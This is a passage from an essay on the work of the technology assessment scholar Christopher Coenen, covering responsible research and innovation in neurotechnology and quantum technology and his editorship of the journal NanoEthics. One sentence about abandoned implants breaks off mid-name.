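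The team combined philosophy of the body, vision assessment, surveys and interviews with users of the technology, and art. ITAS examined the ethical and legal questions, with case studies of neurostimulation and cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve. The cochlear implant is a good choice for a project about "normal" bodies because hearing people tend to see it as a cure, while some deaf people, who have their own language and culture, do not think they need one.

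Biofaction held a short film festival in Vienna in September 2019 and then used the films to start discussions at small tables, which the team called Film World Cafés. In 2022 the German partners brought neurotechnology researchers together with tattoo artists, yoga teachers, dancers and members of the association Cyborgs e.V. for a public event at the Technical University of Berlin.

Most of the results are conceptual. Müller's group developed the concept of "cyberbilities", abilities that arise only when a person and a machine act together. If someone steers a wheelchair through a brain interface whose software guesses the intended direction, it is hard to tell whether the person or the software chose a turn, and therefore who is responsible if the wheelchair hits somebody. Biofaction's team studied neurohackers, who experiment with such interfaces outside universities and companies. The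 title of its 2023 article places them "between egocentric human enhancement and altruistic sacrifice".

In ERA-Net NEURON's account of FUTUREBODY, it was the researchers themselves who called the project "a unique and highly positive experience". Its main strength was that it treated disabled people as experts on technology they live with. In *Life and technology*, ITAS says that RRI in this field requires close cooperation with disadvantaged or particularly affected groups. It is less clear how a gathering with dancers and tattoo artists should change what an implant manufacturer does.

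### Quantum technology before the public debate

Transistors, lasers and magnetic resonance scanners rely on quantum physics. Newer quantum technologies exploit effects such as entanglement, in which particles share a state that cannot be fully described one particle at a time. Engineers hope to use these effects for very sensitive sensors, secure communication, and computers that solve certain problems too hard for ordinary ones.

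In *Responsible research and innovation (RRI) in quantum technology* (2017), Coenen and Grunwald examined a few European policy reports on the field. They assumed that the first stage of a debate matters most, because that is when people settle what a new field means. They had learned this from the early quarrel over Drexler's and Joy's visions of nanotechnology.

They recommended a "strong" form of RRI, meaning that public dialogue should be linked to parliamentary or other central policy processes and inform the decisions made there. They also wanted it to be modest and focused, both in its topics and in the range of people involved. This was another lesson they drew from nanotechnology. A debate that covers topics as different as sunscreen and immortality is too broad to help a committee much with its decisions.

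The article appeared on 17 August 2017, the date on the final version of the SYNENERGENE report, and Coenen and Grunwald thank that project for helping them think about RRI. Yet their proposal looks rather like the opposite of SYNENERGENE, which held over a hundred events on topics from synthetic vanillin to laboratory-grown blood that did not lead up to any particular decision. In 2020 Coenen gave a talk in Delft whose title began "Not always is lay participation an end in itself".

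*Responsible Research and Innovation in Quantum Technologies*, a British briefing that drew on a workshop in March 2015, reported that it was hard to tell at that stage which concerns were specific to quantum technology and which it shared with fields such as nanotechnology. A public dialogue run for Britain's engineering research council in 2018 gives some evidence on whether it is sensible to consult people about a technology they have barely heard of. Participants were confused or bored when they heard how gravity sensors work, but became more positive once they learned that the sensors could help to monitor the climate. Early consultation therefore seems possible if it concerns uses, though a favourable reaction to a good cause is not yet an informed judgement.

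Coenen then wrote a manifesto with Grunwald and three other scholars to keep the field from what Coenen, Grinbaum and colleagues called "fiascos of implementation" in *Quantum Technologies and Society*. Kop (2023) and a large international group also built on the values of RRI in *10 Principles for Responsible Quantum Innovation*.

### Who gets a say in quantum computing

Companies that make quantum computers often say that they are democratising them. In *Democratization of Quantum Technologies* (2022), Seskir, Umbrello, Coenen and the Delft philosopher Pieter Vermaas examined what this means. *Quantum Science and Technology* published the article in 2023. In 2016 IBM put a quantum computer online for anyone to use, and it says it has since spent more than $100 million on education. Other firms followed with similar offers.

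Seskir and colleagues compare this with three ideas of democracy. In a participatory democracy as many people as possible take part in decisions, in a representative one they choose others to speak for them, and in a deliberative one a small but well-informed group reasons its way to a judgement. The companies mostly offer access, which fits none of these ideas. A student in Karlsruhe can run a program on IBM's machine but has no influence on what IBM builds next. The firms also have a commercial reason to offer access, because early users become customers and trained staff. Seskir and colleagues do not criticise them for this, and point out that volunteer groups have used the free machines for their own purposes. They conclude that such efforts are necessary but do not make the field democratic.

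Even access is practical for only some of the technology. Devices that exchange encryption keys using quantum signals cost around €100,000 each. If the price fell a hundredfold, supplying every household in the European Union would still cost about €200 billion.

Much of the article concerns ways of talking that exclude the public. One is the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that nobody understands quantum mechanics, which lecturers often quote. Seskir and colleagues want them to stop, because the remark implies that citizens can never judge the subject and helps shield sellers of "quantum healing" from criticism. This is plausible, but they have no evidence that the remark puts people off, and some may enjoy the mystery.

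Another is the fear that quantum computers will break the encryption that protects the internet. The authors cite a survey in which most experts thought a machine able to break RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, was unlikely within ten years. They prefer to emphasise the work on replacement standards, which the American standards institute NIST had not finished when they wrote. NIST published the first three in 2024. But as the authors partly acknowledge, someone can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it decades later, so the fear is reasonable even if the machine is far off. They can still fairly object when people use this fear to justify restricting much smaller computers that pose no threat.

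The hardest case is the rivalry between states. Seskir and colleagues report that some volunteer groups have stopped working in Russia and China and no longer admit people from there, and that military funding reduces what researchers tell the public. They consider the argument that democracies may need their own quantum technology to protect democratic control, and answer that this gives citizens at most a say within their own country, and little even there once research becomes secret. Their point about secrecy is good, but the international part of their answer is weaker, because no body exists through which the world's citizens could control a technology together, and a government that shared everything would not create one.

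ITAS has since returned to the older label of technology assessment. In 2025 it published the study *Technikfolgenabschätzung für die Quantentechnologien* (technology assessment for quantum technologies). Coenen's page also lists a project called "QuTec: Quantum Technology Innovations for Society".

### Against bureaucrapitalism

By then RRI had lost much of its institutional support. The European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, Horizon Europe, no longer had dedicated funding for it. Four early-career researchers, Danielle Shanley, Joshua Cohen, Nicholas Surber and Shauna Stack, responded in *Looking beyond the ‘horizon’ of RRI* (2022). They described their discomfort with a working life spent on "yet another grant application, for yet another project, for yet another call". They argued that people who study responsibility should make political commitments of their own and look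 for allies in movements such as open science and citizen science, because allies help when a field loses support.

There was already a suspicion that RRI had turned into paperwork. The title of an article on the Human Brain Project raised the question of whether the project's ethics work was a ["proceduralization of reflexivity"](). De Saille, who agreed with Shanley and colleagues on the main points, thought RRI was more likely to become "a meaningless tickbox" than to disappear. She saw some advantage in losing the Commission's support, because RRI could now develop without a sponsor that wanted innovation for the sake of growth.

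In his reply, *Against bureaucrapitalism* (2022), Coenen agrees with the four and goes further. "Bureaucrapitalism" is his word for a global regime that combines a vice from each side of the Cold War: "a metastasising, uncontrolled bureaucracy that organises meaningless and destructive competition". He argues that researchers who depend on short projects cannot easily criticise the system that funds their next one. He wants more solidarity among academic staff, including professors, and alliances with working-class people outside the universities, because public engagement mostly reaches the educated middle classes.

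He wrote the reply in March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and much of it is about war. RRI scholars can influence technology only by working close to it, and he asks how close they can stay as armies and arms companies grow more interested in the same research. He mentions the civil clause, by which some German universities commit to purely civilian research. The clause would be hard to apply to quantum sensors, which can guide a submarine as well as monitor groundwater.

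The reply is convincing as a description of academic life, which Coenen knows from coordinating SYNENERGENE, a project with 27 partners and a final report full of event counts. It is less precise as a diagnosis, because funders have more good proposals than money and solidarity gives them no way to choose. Haugland and Myklebust (2026) return to the history of RRI in the European Union in *Commitment Issues in Science & Technology Studies*, whose subtitle refers to "the Necessity of Compromising One's Principles". SYNENERGENE would not have been funded without some compromise of that kind.

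### Abandoned implants, trust and assistive robots

A neural implant can outlast the company that made it. When the American firm Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, which gave blind people a limited form of sight, users were left with hardware in their eyes that nobody might be able to repair. Georgios Kouvas­

Coenen wrote *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* with Hommrich, Stieglitz, Elger and Jotterand. ITAS lists the four-page *Nature Medicine* article for 2025.

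Ethics review of a single trial is not enough to solve this problem. A committee can require the company to promise aftercare, but the company cannot keep that promise if it goes bankrupt. Protection has to come from arrangements that outlast the company, such as money set aside in advance or technical documents that another manufacturer or a hospital can use. One of the best arguments for RRI is that engineers and funders can make these arrangements at little expense before the first operation, but can hardly make them at all afterwards.

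Coenen's page also lists IANUS ("Inspiring and Anchoring Trust in Science, Research and Innovation"). ITAS describes it as a broad study of trust, alongside iRECS, a narrower project on research ethics. One of his 2025 publications compares science journalists and public trust in Germany, Italy and Lithuania. Journalists are an awkward group for such work, as SYNENERGENE had already found when it gave them their own forum, because they can help the public trust good research only if they remain free to expose bad research.

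Three further projects concern AI and robots. KI-SIGS deals with AI for health systems, and CoCoAI with cooperative and communicative AI methods for diagnosis from medical images. JuBot develops versatile assistive robots for everyday life. ITAS describes the aims of this work more than its results, so it is too early to say what Coenen's group has changed about the machines. JuBot's full name, "Jung bleiben mit Robotern", means "staying young with robots". This is an odd promise from an institute that criticises ableism, since an old person who needs help getting dressed may want a reliable robot without wanting to be young.

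## Editing the journal NanoEthics

Coenen has edited *NanoEthics* since about 2013, and nanoethics has gone out of fashion in that time. The field studies the ethical questions that nanotechnology raises. In *Opening the Field of Nanoethics*, the French philosopher Bensaude-Vincent (2010) listed the usual ones: the risks of nanoparticles, patents, surveillance devices too small to see, human enhancement, and the fair distribution of benefits and burdens. She added that none of these questions is specific to nanotechnology.

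### A field of its own?

In 2003 three Canadian researchers complained that hardly anyone was publishing serious work on the ethics of nanotechnology, and urged others to start. According to Ferrari's *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* (2010), their appeal led philosophers to debate whether a special nanoethics was necessary and what would be new about it.

Part of the trouble was that nobody could define nanotechnology precisely. The US National Science Foundation put the nanoscale between 1 and 100 nanometres, but also allowed for work below 0.1 and above 100. The European Commission gave no figures. Almost everything experimental scientists handle has some structure at this scale, so defining the field by scale excludes very little. A sunscreen and a computer chip can both qualify, though they raise quite different moral questions.

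Chemistry World's *Nanotechnology gets its first ethics journal* reported that when the journal appeared in 2007, its first contributors broadly agreed that bioethics and computer ethics had already addressed many of its issues, including privacy, safety and machine intelligence. In the same article, the philosopher of science Arie Rip replied that nanotechnology made implanted chips and microscopic robots more realistic, and Patrick Lin of the Nanoethics Group, a Californian think tank, thought that this made the old questions more urgent. Greater urgency is a good reason to write about these questions, but it does not make nanoethics a separate discipline.

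Grunwald thought the case for an independent nanoethics was exaggerated, because nanotechnology raised hardly any completely new ethical questions. He did see some novelty in the large role of visions in public debate and in the meeting of previously separate lines of ethical thought. Ferrari lists four arguments for the field that Grunwald rejected. Supporters said that nanoethics must have a subject because so much money had gone into it, that a field need not study anything new, that branches of ethics could merge just as the sciences behind nanotechnology had, and that familiar problems had become harder. The argument from money is poor, since governments can fund a field that exists only in name. The argument about harder problems is better, and Grunwald agreed that nanotechnology had changed the weight of some known questions. But he feared that the search for novelty would distract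 people from examining the visions behind the research.

The American philosopher Fritz Allhoff found no ethical issues unique to nanotechnology, but he defended nanoethics on practical grounds, because the technology would affect society in many ways and somebody had to think about them. This seems right, because novelty is a poor test of importance. If nanoparticles damage workers' lungs, the problem is more serious because asbestos did the same earlier. The example also supports the science writer Philip Ball, who called a new field of nanoethics "a grave and possibly dangerous distortion". People who think they face a new kind of problem may forget what they learned from earlier ones such as asbestos.

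There was also little to study yet. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, pointed out that the nanomachines most likely to raise new questions did not exist, while existing nanotechnology raised only a narrow set of familiar ones. Broad agreement seemed to be forming only on the need to investigate how nanoparticles affect health and the environment.

In *Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics*, published in the journal's first volume, Swierstra and Rip (2007) doubted that there was a specific nanoethics. They thought there was an ethics of new and emerging science and technology (NEST), in which people repeat the same patterns of argument about one technology after another. Another early contributor, Rob Sparrow, described one such pattern, in which nanoscientists call their work revolutionary when there is money to be made but say it is centuries old when someone proposes to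 regulate it. Synthetic biologists can easily do the same. Swierstra and Rip left room for a few issues specific to nanotechnology, such as the effects of size, but most of their programme does not depend on it. The journal later widened its scope beyond nanotechnology in a similar way.

### From Weckert to Coenen

The founding editor of *NanoEthics*, John Weckert, is a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia who is known for his work in computer ethics. As early as November 2000, he was due to ask a Sydney forum on nanotechnology whether powerful computers that behaved like humans would have moral rights, according to Charles Sturt University's *Small things, big problems?* (2000). Springer launched the journal in 2007 with the subtitle "Ethics for Technologies that Converge at the Nanoscale".

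Weckert invited Coenen to succeed him. Coenen took over gradually and later wrote that the issues of 2013 were still very much Weckert's work. His enhancement paper with Grunwald and Ferrari had appeared in the journal in 2012. By 2016 the journal's subtitle was "Studies of New and Emerging Technologies".

That was also the name of a book series published by S.NET, a scholarly society, and Coenen had helped edit its 2013 and 2014 volumes. S.NET began as the Society for the Study of Nanoscience and Emerging Technologies. IGERT's *Society for the Study of Nanoscience and Emerging Technologies* announced its founding and a first conference in Seattle in September 2009, and described it as a home for social scientists and humanities scholars that also welcomed scientists and engineers. The society had dropped "Nanoscience" from its name by January 2016, when *Society for the Study of New and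 Emerging Technologies Launches New Website* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2016) reported on its plans.

Coenen sat on the society's board, according to KIT's short biography. The society held its sixth annual meeting in Karlsruhe in September 2014, and the book of abstracts, *Better Technologies with No Regret?* (2014), has sections on robotics, food and genetically modified organisms as well as nanotechnology. Coenen called the society and the journal siblings in the title of an editorial, *S.NET and NanoEthics* (2015). The two served largely the same scholars, who could present a paper at the meeting and then send it to the journal.

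Ten people joined the editorial board in 2017, including Bensaude-Vincent and René von Schomberg, a pioneer of responsible innovation. Two others were Grunwald, Coenen's director at ITAS, and Gregor Wolbring, Coenen's co-author. Such ties are common in small fields, and two of the new members had publicly doubted that nanoethics was a separate subject. Still, an editor whose board includes his own director has to take particular care when colleagues submit articles.

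Coenen announced a new statement of the journal's purpose in 2018. The current *Aims and scope* page covers biotechnology, neurotechnology and information technology, and includes an invitation for work that combines art and science. It also mentions the future of humanity in the age of "technoscience", which is research in which understanding and making cannot be separated. Further down, the page still includes the original description, which says the journal will concentrate on nanotechnology.

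### The editorials

Coenen spends most of each editorial introducing the articles in the issue, and he praises nearly all of them. He gives his own opinions between these introductions, and from 2020 they are more openly political.

Early in 2016 Coenen wrote that debate on responsible innovation had social, economic and political blind spots. One of the articles he was introducing dealt with the safety of workers in American nanotechnology laboratories, a subject that had received less attention than other parts of nanotechnology regulation. He also defended the place of art in such debates, using the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's idea that a work of art cannot settle what a society should do but can influence the argument by changing how people understand their own needs. He therefore did not want projects to use art merely to attract an audience.

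*Visions Making Sense of the Present and Co-Creating the Future* (2017) discusses who produces visions of the future and introduces a set of articles on "visioneering", the historian Patrick McCray's word for developing and promoting an all-embracing vision of the technological future. Coenen said that many engineers now avoid grand visions for fear of seeming deluded, while some social scientists are very optimistic. He therefore found C. P. Snow's claim from the 1950s, that scientists had the future in their bones while literary people wished it did not exist, less plausible than ever. He argued that people who engage in visioneering are responsible for it, because visions affect attitudes and funding, and he called for "historically informed, culturally diverse and more participatory deliberation" about them.

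The articles applied this approach to energy systems, laboratory-grown meat and 3D printing. Ministries have to make decisions about these subjects, so this partly addresses the worry that researchers who study visions neglect real problems. Martin Sand, one of the section's two guest editors, had warned in the journal a year earlier against exaggerating the role of visioneers. If they have little influence, it makes less sense to hold them responsible for how a technology develops.

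In *Science, Technology and the Public* (2018), Coenen discussed how researchers view the public. Regula Valérie Burri had interviewed Swiss nanoscientists and found four views of public engagement, which she called educational, paternalistic, elitist and economistic. Social scientists and policymakers tend to promote a fifth, dialogue between equals. Coenen added that playful events can work particularly well when the sides of a controversy are entrenched. He based this on events he took part in as coordinator of the SYNENERGENE project, so it is more an informed impression than a tested finding.

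The same issue contains good evidence of fairness. In April the journal had published an article by Kristen Lyons and Naomi Smith that sharply criticised the food standards agency of Australia and New Zealand over nanoparticles in food. The agency's chief executive, Mark Booth, replied in detail in this issue and disputed several of their claims, and the journal linked the two texts.

Coenen's *Neuroethics (and Beyond)* (2020) is partly about optogenetics, a technique for controlling nerve cells with light, which might one day let doctors alter memories. He singled out an unusual objection, that removing traumatic memories might also remove a motive for protest. People who share a traumatic experience, such as sexual abuse or racial discrimination, may join forces against its causes, as the #MeToo and Black Lives Matter movements did. Patients have no duty to go on suffering for a movement,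 so the objection is hardly a reason to refuse them the treatment, though it is a reason to worry about institutions that offer it in place of reform.

He also praised a study in which Johannes Kögel and Gregor Wolbring interviewed people who use brain-computer interfaces as therapy. Users need strong concentration, control of their emotions and some tolerance of pain. Using a device meant to make up for a missing ability therefore requires several other abilities, which designers can easily overlook if they think only about the missing one.

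*In Times of Crisis* (2020), on the Covid-19 pandemic, is the most political of that year's editorials. Coenen quoted at length from a newspaper interview with a woman in Denver who disinfected hospitals for ten dollars an hour with only gloves and aprons for protection. He proposed taxing companies and the rich as heavily as in the decade after the Second World War, and using the money to raise all essential workers' pay to upper-middle-class levels. He gave no estimate of the cost, and admitted that much of this sounded "highly unrealistic".

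He gave a more theoretical account of his politics in *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, which closed the 2021 volume and came out in January 2022. The title recalls Karl Marx's remark that philosophers had only interpreted the world, when the point was to change it. Coenen was reviewing a section on "emancipatory technology studies", whose guest editors wanted to open the design of technology to democratic negotiation and to do research with people at the bottom of society. One contributor, Jamie Woodcock, had worked with Deliveroo riders in London since before their first strike in 2016, to understand their work and to help them organise.

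Coenen argued that liberalism strongly shaped applied ethics, and that nobody should mistake the liberal view of the world for the world itself. In the riders' case, an ethicist might ask whether the delivery app protects their data and whether they have agreed to its terms. Coenen would also ask who owns the app and why the riders cannot afford to refuse. He is right that applied ethicists often take the employment relationship as given. But he goes too far when he says that liberalism can rarely understand capitalism, since liberal philosophers such as John Rawls wrote a great deal about property and the distribution of wealth.

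The editorial also contains the word "bureaucrapitalism", two months before he wrote his reply on responsible innovation. He agreed with several contributors that the excitement about nanotechnology was "well and truly over", but thought social research on it had matured.

The journal has also published views that differ from his politics. In the same review he welcomed Maciej Jarota's analysis of European safety rules for nanomaterials, which draws on the Catholic view of human work. He also regularly introduced technical studies of standards and toxicity. But editorials do not show which manuscripts he rejected, so they are better evidence of his interests than of how he selects articles.

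### Open access and the journal today

In *Changes* (2022), Coenen announced that *NanoEthics* would publish only open-access articles from January 2023 and had stopped accepting others in November. Readers can now download every new article for free, and the author's institution or funder pays a fee when the journal accepts an article.

Springer Nature waives the charge for corresponding authors in low-income countries and halves it for those in lower-middle-income countries whose economies were smaller than 200 billion dollars in 2021. It also temporarily waived the charge for authors in Ukraine. Authors in India, a lower-middle-income country with a far larger economy, get no automatic discount. They can plead financial need, but only when they submit the manuscript, before they know whether it will be accepted. Projekt DEAL, a collective arrangement between German institutions and the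 publisher, covered Coenen's own editorial.

Coenen explained these terms without criticising them. This is a little surprising, because earlier that year he had attacked researchers' dependence on project money, and publication charges are hardest on scholars who have none. He may not have felt free to criticise his publisher's policy while announcing it. He was more enthusiastic about replacing special issues with topical collections, often with guest editors, on subjects such as quantum technologies and the meeting of art and science.

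He devoted much of the rest of the editorial to the war in Ukraine, opposing sanctions against all academics in Russia and Belarus. He argued that scholars had not excluded American and British universities during the Iraq War, and that a rule that required excluding universities every time would destroy the international academic community within decades. He accepted that a system like Nazi Germany's might justify sanctions. The comparison with Iraq shows that universities have been inconsistent, but not which decision was wrong. His case is stronger for individual authors than for institutions, because a university can end a joint project with a state laboratory while a journal still judges manuscripts by their quality. He invited submissions from all post-socialist countries, naming Belarus, Russia and Ukraine.

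The journal has since absorbed *Life Sciences, Society and Policy*, which continues as one of its collections and strengthens its coverage of biotechnology. Its home page, *NanoEthics*, gives an impact factor of 1.1 for 2023, so articles from the previous two years received about one citation each on average that year. Downloads fell from about 187,000 in 2023 to 149,000 in 2024, and the median wait for a first decision rose from 50 to 109 days. Two years of figures are too few to attribute these changes to open access or the editor, but a wait of more than three months matters to young researchers on short contracts. The home page names Coenen as the only editor-in-chief, and ITAS still listed him as the journal's leading editor in April 2026.
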